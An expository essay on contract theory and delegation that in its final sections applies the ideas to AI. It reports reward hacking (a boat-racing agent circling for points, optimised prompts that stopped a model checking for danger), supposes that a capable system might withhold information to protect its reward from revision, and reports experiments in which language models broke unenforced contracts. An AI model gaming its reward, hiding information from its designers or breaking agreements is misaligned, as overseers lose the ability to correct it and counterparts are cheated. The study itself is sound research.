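Head office would like the manager to use a standard of 7 every time. A manager who has used two approvals early becomes too strict, and one who still has an approval at the end will use it on anything. These departures from the standard lower head office's average gain from 3.5 to 2.3.

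### Paying for restraint with future units

In *Dynamic Allocation without Money*, Guo and Hörner (2020) found a better scheme for an agent who always wants the good on offer, such as a patient who would enjoy a nurse's attention even when the need isn't urgent. The principal never learns what the good was worth to the agent, but can commit to a rule for the whole relationship.

In Guo and Hörner's two-round example, a unit costs 2.25 to supply, and its value to the agent today is equally likely to be 3 or 1. The value stays the same tomorrow with probability 0.6. Under a quota of one unit, an agent with a low value today waits and takes tomorrow's unit regardless of its value. That unit is worth only 1.8 on average, less than it costs, and the principal's average gain across both cases is 0.15. Guo and Hörner's scheme gives an agent who waits only a 56 percent chance of getting tomorrow's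 unit. This is just enough to make waiting worthwhile, because 0.56 × 1.8 is about 1, the value of taking a unit today. It raises the principal's gain to 0.25. If the value stayed the same with probability 0.8, the quota would produce a loss, but the new scheme would still gain 0.07.

In an endless relationship, the agent is entitled to claim a certain number of units in a row without having to justify the claims. The entitlement falls by one each round, but an agent who passes up the current unit gets extra units added at the end. At first the agent claims a unit only when its value is high, as the principal wants. Eventually the entitlement either runs out, and the agent never gets another unit, or becomes unlimited, and the agent gets every unit from then on. With the values in the example, and if each round's value is independent of the last, the agent is five times as likely to end up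 with nothing as with every unit.

The principal accepts these bad endings because the prospect of them keeps earlier decisions efficient. Simpler schemes can lose much of the surplus. Guo and Hörner cite a study of people exchanging favours in which a rule that counted every favour equally lost up to 30 percent of it. *Resource Allocation with Midterm Review* (2026) studies another tool, a public signal about the agent's needs that arrives partway through and that the principal uses to screen the agent.

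### When the principal can change course

An unlimited entitlement requires a principal who can't back out. In the example, the principal loses 0.25 per round on average by supplying every unit, and so would stop if free to do so.

In *Repeated delegation*, Lipnowski and Ramos (2020) study a principal who, each period, either freezes spending or lets the agent decide on a project. Only the agent can judge a project's returns, and the agent wants to adopt every project. The principal rewards restraint today by allowing some bad projects later, but cannot promise to do so indefinitely. The best agreements follow what Lipnowski and Ramos call a "Dynamic Capital Budget", which has two regimes. As Guo and Hörner describe the result, the principal gives projects away when the agent is owed enough, and the relationship eventually ends.

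We can use the earlier numbers to estimate roughly how much a principal can promise. If the agent approves only high-value units, the principal gains 0.375 per round. Suppose the principal has promised the agent k rounds of free approvals and expects perfect restraint from then on. Keeping this promise is better for the principal than stopping only if δᵏ is at least 0.4, which allows up to eight free rounds at δ = 0.9 and 17 at δ = 0.95. The true limit is lower because the agent will also want rewards for later restraint.

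A principal's inability to commit can also shift power to the agent. *Regret-Minimizing Project Choice* (2023) considers an agent who knows which projects exist and decides which to propose. A principal who cannot commit will choose the best project proposed, so the agent proposes only their own favourite. A principal with full commitment could threaten to choose nothing.

*Full Discretion is Inevitable* shows that an agent's patience can hurt the principal when the two must settle on a single project. Each period the principal announces which projects are acceptable, and the agent either picks one or stays silent. If the principal cannot commit to future limits and the agent is patient enough, the principal gives the agent full discretion.

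### How past rewards entrench power

An agent can keep discretion permanently, even if the principal cannot commit to it, as long as the principal still gains something from it. *Power dynamics in organizations* (Li, Matouschek and Powell, 2017) uses this to explain why some employees keep power that no longer serves the firm. An earlier draft, *The Burden of Past Promises* (Li, Matouschek and Powell, 2014), describes this as rewarding employees "with control rather than cash".

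In the model, the owner can choose a safe project or let an employee decide. The employee's favourite project is always available, and the owner's favourite sometimes is too. The owner sees which project the employee chose but not whether the owner's favourite was available. Neither party can commit, and either can leave.

| Project | Owner's payoff | Employee's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's favourite | 6 | 1 |
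| Safe project | 3 | 3 |
| Employee's favourite | 1 | 6 |

If the owner's favourite option is available 60 percent of the time and the employee always chooses it when possible, the owner's average payoff is 4 per period. To encourage this, the owner promises the employee a better future whenever they choose that option and a worse one whenever they choose their own favourite. As with dismissals based on private appraisals, an employee who has done nothing wrong can be hurt by bad luck, in this case because the owner's favourite was unavailable.

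After enough good choices, the employee gets permanent discretion and stops considering the owner's interests, so the owner earns only 1 per period. After enough bad ones, the owner takes over for good and earns 3, or in some cases the relationship ends. Both outcomes reduce the owner's profits. The owner delays them as long as possible because the prospect of losing a promised reward motivates the employee at no cost to the owner.

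An owner who has granted permanent discretion would earn more by returning to the safe project if the employee stayed, but the employee would see this as a broken promise and leave. If the discount factor δ is at least 2/3, earning 3 once and nothing afterwards is no better for the owner than earning 1 in every period. Two identical firms can therefore end up with different structures because of early luck, and the less profitable one can't copy the other without losing its employee.

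Most employees cannot pay for a job up front. If they could, and then earned a bonus for each choice the owner liked, the terms could stay the same forever and nobody's power would become entrenched. Li, Matouschek and Powell found that when the employee has no money, rewarding them with cash works no better than rewarding them with control, and sometimes works worse.

They suggest this may explain why Sears closed its struggling catalogue business only after analysts had urged it to for years. At Apple in the 1990s, according to a management study they quote, engineers who had created the company's early successes refused to accept tighter control when computers became a commodity. These cases show that entrenchment happens, but not that it began as a reward. Sears' managers may just have misjudged the business, and Apple's engineers may have been hard to replace.

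### Rulebooks that outlast a crisis

Employees who use their initiative also have to trust the firm to reward it. For years, the department store chain Nordstrom had one rule: "Use good judgment in all situations." *Rulebooks in Relational Contracts* (Li, Mukherjee and Vasconcelos, 2019) explains why a firm might replace such freedom with standard procedures in a crisis, and why doing so may cause lasting harm.

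As in Li and Matouschek's model, the firm sometimes fails to pay a discretionary bonus because it is short of cash, which workers cannot verify. Each missed bonus shrinks the next one the firm can credibly promise, and after too many in a row, it introduces a rulebook. Following the rules produces worse results than using initiative, but it is easier for the worker and requires a smaller bonus.

Suppose adapting to each customer costs the worker 4 and always succeeds, while following a rulebook costs 1 and succeeds 70 percent of the time. Before the rulebook exists, a reward of 4 is enough to make the worker adapt, because not adapting causes obvious damage. Once it exists, the worker can follow it instead. Adapting then costs 3 more and raises the chance of success by 30 percentage points, so for the worker to choose it, success must be worth 3/0.3 = 10 more to them than failure.

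When the firm has cash again, it can restore discretion, but the worker still knows the easier method. So the firm has to give the worker more of the surplus, which leaves it less able to survive the next crisis. The relationship ends after enough consecutive missed bonuses. The firm may introduce the rules even while it can still afford to reward initiative, because smaller promises are easier to keep in a long crisis.

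Hewlett-Packard gave its divisions great freedom through the 1970s, centralized during a difficult period in the early 1980s and decentralized again within a decade. This matches the predicted swings, but firms may centralize in a crisis simply to cut costs or coordinate their divisions. The example also doesn't show whether initiative was harder to motivate afterwards. A study could test that by comparing employees' conduct before and after a temporary rulebook.

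### Rules for delegating decisions

These results suggest some practical rules, though most of them come from models rather than field tests.

| Rule | Result behind it | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Promise not to overrule only when keeping the agent's trust is worth more than blocking a bad decision | Baker and colleagues | A rare decision is large enough to outweigh all future dealings |
| Let agents who always want to spend more decide freely up to a limit | Alonso and Matouschek | The bias is large and the best choice is usually small |
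| Set one quota for many similar decisions | Jackson and Sonnenschein; Frankel | The agent ranks options differently, or there are few decisions |
| Give agents part of what they save as later discretion | Guo and Hörner | The principal cannot commit, or the agent's needs hardly change |
| Cap saved-up discretion if the principal is free to back out | Lipnowski and Ramos | An agent at the cap gains nothing more from restraint |
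| Reward good decisions with money rather than permanent authority | Li, Matouschek and Powell | The agent has no money to put at risk |
| Avoid introducing a rulebook to get through a short crisis | Li, Mukherjee and Vasconcelos | The relationship would end without one, or less able staff need the guidance |

Exceptions are especially dangerous for quotas. If head office grants a fourth approval whenever an outstanding project turns up late, the manager can safely use the first three on weaker projects. If head office takes back unused approvals, the manager will use them sooner. A firm that expects to make exceptions should set aside a small reserve of approvals and announce in advance who can use it and when.

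Head office can also have someone else evaluate a random sample of rejected projects to check whether the manager ranks projects the same way head office does. If the rejected projects look as good as the approved ones, the manager is choosing on some other basis, and a smaller quota would not help.

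## Agents that learn and artificial agents

An agent with a budget of approvals has to work out how using one today will affect the rest of the relationship. Many people do not plan that far ahead. A new employee may just try things and keep doing what pays. Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues asked how a principal would treat an agent known to learn this way in *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (2024).

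### Learning from past pay

Regret measures how well an agent has learned. It compares what the agent earned with what the best single action would have earned if the agent had chosen it in every round:

regret = maxₐ Σ uₜ(a) − Σ uₜ(aₜ),

where uₜ(a) is the payoff from action a in round t, after the cost of effort, and aₜ is the action the agent took. A learning rule is "no-regret" if average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on.

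Many simple no-regret rules are also mean-based, meaning that the agent keeps a running total of what each action would have earned so far and rarely chooses an action whose total is far below the best. Early rounds count as much as recent ones, so an agent with a long history of good pay reacts slowly when the pay stops.

Guruganesh and colleagues show how a principal can use this delay. In their example, with all amounts multiplied by 12, a success is worth 12 to the principal. Thorough work costs the agent 6 and always succeeds, standard work costs 2 and succeeds half the time, and idling costs nothing and always fails. If the contract gives the agent a fixed share of each success, a share of one third is just enough to induce standard work, and two thirds is just enough to induce thorough work. Either share leaves the principal 4 per round on average, and no other fixed contract does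 better.

Now suppose the principal offers slightly more than two thirds for 50 rounds, then nothing for another 50.

| After round | Score for idling | Score for standard work | Score for thorough work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 75 | 0 | 50 | −50 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | −200 |

When the pay stops, the agent drops from thorough to standard work, because until round 100 standard work still has a better score than idling. The principal gets 50 rounds of standard work for free and averages 5 per round instead of 4. The agent earns 100 in the first half and loses it all in the second, but it has no regret, because no single action repeated in all 100 rounds would have earned more than zero.

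Guruganesh and colleagues call this a free-fall contract. They proved that it is the principal's best strategy against a mean-based agent if the work can only succeed or fail, or if the principal uses only linear contracts.

### Who gains, and for how long

Sometimes both parties earn more under a free-fall contract than under a fixed one. Suppose the agent can do a small, medium or large job, worth 20, 40 or 80 to the principal, at a cost to the agent of 2, 14 or 46. The best fixed contract gives the agent 10 percent of the job's value, which is just enough for the small job. The principal then earns 18 per round and the agent earns nothing. The best free-fall contract over 100 rounds pays the agent 80 percent for 75 rounds and nothing afterwards. The agent does the large job in the first 75 rounds and the medium job in the last 25. On average, the principal earns 22 per round and the agent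 earns 10.

An agent can avoid the trap by checking, for each action, whether another would have been better in the rounds when they chose it. In the first example, the agent did standard work only in the unpaid rounds, and would have saved 100 by idling in them. Economists call this kind of regret swap regret. If the agent's rule eliminates it too, the principal can do no better than the best fixed contract. But the agent in the second example would then lose the 10 per round.

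The principal must also know when the relationship will end. If the first example lasts 1,000 rounds instead of 100, the principal has to return to a one-third share after round 100 to keep the agent working, and the average over the whole relationship is only 4.1. Guruganesh and colleagues proved that the advantage a principal can guarantee over the best fixed contract shrinks towards zero as the range of possible end dates widens. A known last period undermines promises between people who look ahead, but a principal facing a mean-based learner can use it to decide when to stop paying.

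These results are theorems about a model, and most people would quickly notice if their commission fell to zero. The model is more plausible where the rules are unclear, as for an intern who has to discover which work is rewarded. A researcher could test it by ending an unannounced reward for workers who had received it for different lengths of time. If they are mean-based learners, those who had received it longest should take longest to adjust.

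### When the principal has to learn

A principal who does not know the agent's costs may also have to find a good contract by trial and error. Later work suggests that this is another reason to keep contracts simple. A principal who tries only linear contracts can keep the total loss from learning to roughly T^(2/3) over T rounds (*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, 2026). *Minimax-Optimal Online Contract Design with Unrestricted Bounded Contracts* (Ai, Simchi-Levi and Zhong, 2026) studies contracts with a separate payment for each of m outcomes. In the worst case, the loss grows as T^(m/(m+1)), so each extra outcome slows learning.

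Ignoring constant factors, the average loss per round over a million rounds is about 0.01 for a linear contract and 0.28 for a contract with ten separate payments. However, the linear contract's loss is measured against the best linear contract, which may be worse than a more complicated one.

The principal and the agent may both be learning at once. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025) points out that a principal who responded only to the agents' current behaviour would cut their share to zero before they had learned to refuse. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) reports an experiment with small Llama 3.2 language models and mathematics problems. The principal tried 21 shares over 3,000 episodes and settled close to the one that theory recommends, but the researchers had frozen the agent after training, so it could not adapt to the principal.

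### A reward function as an incomplete contract

In reinforcement learning, engineers train an AI system with a reward function, which scores its actions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that this function is like an incomplete contract. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system drove in circles to hit targets that earned points and never finished the race.

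"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" argues that reward functions have gaps for much the same reasons that contracts do. Designers cannot think of every situation, and covering more of them takes time and money. Some goals cannot be put into a form that current training methods can use, just as some aspects of performance cannot be verified in court. Designers may also plan to revise the reward later. A capable system that expected this might withhold information to protect its current reward, much as Laffont and Tirole's efficient contractor hides its efficiency from the government.

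Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a conflict of interest arises as soon as an AI system's reward differs from what people really want. They are answering the objection that designers choose an AI system's goal, whereas human agents come with their own interests.

Their main point is that custom and law fill the gaps in a contract. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas for $200 may not mention hurricanes or rotten peas, but people know roughly what should happen in either case. Custom and law can't fill the gaps in a reward function unless the system can work out what terms people would consider implied, and they propose research on how to build systems that can.

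Stańczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, apply the argument to large language models. Developers often train these models by asking people which of two answers they prefer. They fit a reward r to each answer so that the probability of preferring the first is

exp(r₁)/(exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)).

A reward difference of 1 means about 73 percent of people would choose the answer with the higher reward. But the comparisons cover only a few of the situations in which a model will be used, and they can reward the wrong thing, such as length instead of usefulness. A model may also violate a local norm, for example by suggesting a bar to someone in a place where alcohol is prohibited.

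Language models are trained on large amounts of human writing, so their training is more likely than a boat-racing program's to cover human norms. But Stańczak and colleagues argue that the values models learn this way are mainly Western and can become outdated. A model may also fail to follow a norm that it can describe correctly.

The comparison with contracts is weakest on consent. A model in training has no outside option, so nothing corresponds to the participation constraint, although Stańczak and colleagues treat a model as rejecting the contract if training fails to produce the desired behaviour.

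### What relational contracts require of an artificial agent

A firm that uses a language model to deal with suppliers still has a reputation, records of past deals and other suppliers to turn to. The model only has to act as though these matter. Motivating the model itself with a promise requires much more.

| Requirement | What would have to be true of the system |
|---|---|
| It values future dealings | Its goals extend beyond the current task |
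| It remembers | It has a record of how each party behaved |
| It has something to lose | Being replaced would leave it worse off by its own goals |
| It believes the promise | It has evidence that the principal will keep it |

A system can meet only some of these conditions. For example, a user could give a model a complete record of past dealings, but the record would not give the model a stake in future ones.

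Belief in promises may also vary from model to model. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) measured 20 models' estimates of how trustworthy people would be in a game where one player sends money and the other decides how much to return. These estimates helped predict the models' own decisions in the game.

Artificial agents might also be able to make credible promises even when they expect no future dealings. Sajja and Zimmermann (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, consider an agent that chooses a plan and sticks to it. If others can predict the plan, perhaps by running a copy of the same model, they will refuse to deal with an agent that intends to exploit them. Keeping promises is then in the agent's interest even in a single transaction. However, this deters only breaches that would leave the other party worse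 off than having no contract, so an agent could still withhold a small final payment without losing the deal.

### Costly effort for someone else

Experiments can show how particular models respond to incentives, though the results depend heavily on the instructions. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, gave models a choice between answering a question for a reward of 0.35 and paying a cost k to discover a danger facing a partner. Discovering it was worth 1 to the team, of which the model received a share α. Checking for danger therefore paid off for the model itself only if

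α > 0.35 + k.

Malenfant varied the share and the cost over 3,015 decisions for each of five models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Nemotron-3 Ultra and Claude Opus 4.8 switched at close to the predicted share, with average errors of 0.013, 0.024 and 0.030. Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Fable 5 checked more than half the time at every setting. Fable 5 checked in 97.9 percent of the decisions where checking was against its interest, although it answered every question about the payoffs correctly.

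Fable 5 was still an unreliable partner. In the full game, which Malenfant ran with 18 models, each model also had to warn its partner and act on warnings it received. Fable 5 checked for danger only 27 percent of the time and its teams never succeeded, while teams of GPT-5.6 Sol always did.

Malenfant also used an automatic method to rewrite the models' instructions so that the models would score higher. Muse Spark 1.1's success rate rose from 22 to 100 percent, but the model almost stopped checking. The new instructions relied on the most attractive option always being the dangerous one. Success fell to 12.5 percent when Malenfant removed this pattern and to zero when the pattern was reversed. As in the boat race, the reward depended on the result, not on the work the designer wanted.

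### Keeping a contract

Fehr, Klein and Schmidt found that people who met only once did best with a bonus the principal was free to withhold. Samuel Kirshner, Yiwen Pan and Jason Wu studied contract design under moral hazard with language models in *The AI Agent's Dilemma* (2025).

Sajja and Zimmermann tested whether models keep an agreement when breaking it is more profitable. A customer and a caterer had an unenforced contract for 11 weeks of alternating payments and deliveries. The researchers tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol against a program that kept the contract as long as the other side did.

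As customers, GPT-5.6 Sol agents broke the contract first in 90 percent of games, typically by withholding the last payment once they had all the food. As caterers, the models broke it first in 16 to 42 percent of games, compared with 3 percent for a program designed to comply. Making the contracts easier to fulfil did not reduce breaches, so difficulty was not the main cause.

By default, the researchers instructed the models to maximize their own utility. In further tests, they added a sentence telling the models either not to break the contract first, or that the game was repeated and they might lose future contracts with the same party if they breached. With these additions, breaches fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent of games, but the models also earned less.

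The second sentence shows that these models respond to being told about future business, which may be enough for a firm that writes their instructions. But no later contract followed, and the agent in each game had no memory of earlier games. The experiment therefore did not test whether losing a partner's trust would teach the models to keep promises.

Another approach is to use contracts that execute automatically. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), six language models negotiated contracts in a board game. A player who could reach the goal alone gained no significant advantage from a contract, perhaps because the models tended to settle for balanced terms instead of using a strong bargaining position.

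### Hold-up without a sense of entitlement

*Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (Yao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with people in a hold-up game. A seller could spend 8 to adapt a product for one buyer, raising its value to that buyer from 10 to 22. Under one contract, the buyer had an option to buy the product at 15 and could not renegotiate. The buyer would use the option only if the seller had adapted the product, so adapting it earned the seller a profit of 7. Under a renegotiable option, the buyer could offer a much lower price after the seller had paid for the adaptation.

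The human results come from an earlier experiment by Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz. The models were Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

| Contract | Human pairs in which the seller invested | Model pairs in which the seller invested |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5% | 0% |
| Fixed price of 15 | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option at 15, no renegotiation | 90.9% | 100% |
| Option at 15, renegotiable | 67.2% | 0% |

The models behaved as theories of renegotiation predict purely self-interested parties will. In those theories, a renegotiable option contract is no better than no contract, yet it encouraged people to invest. Hoppe and Schmitz attribute this to the contract's effect on what people felt entitled to, as in Hart and Moore's theory. Yao and colleagues found no such effect in these models. The results were nearly the same when they removed the instruction to maximize profit, or the sentence saying the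 deal was a one-off. But the human and model experiments used different procedures, so the exact size of the gaps between their results means little.

These results may not hold for other models. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* that OpenAI's GPT-4o cooperated too much and responded little to incentives, while o3-mini, also from OpenAI, came closer to maximizing its payoff.

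Researchers could test relational contracting by having pairs of models trade over many rounds with a shared record of past conduct, and telling some pairs in advance which round would be the last. They could also erase the record for some pairs while leaving the instructions unchanged. Erasing the record should lead to more breaches if keeping promises depends on the relationship, but make no difference if it depends only on the information about the future in the models' instructions.
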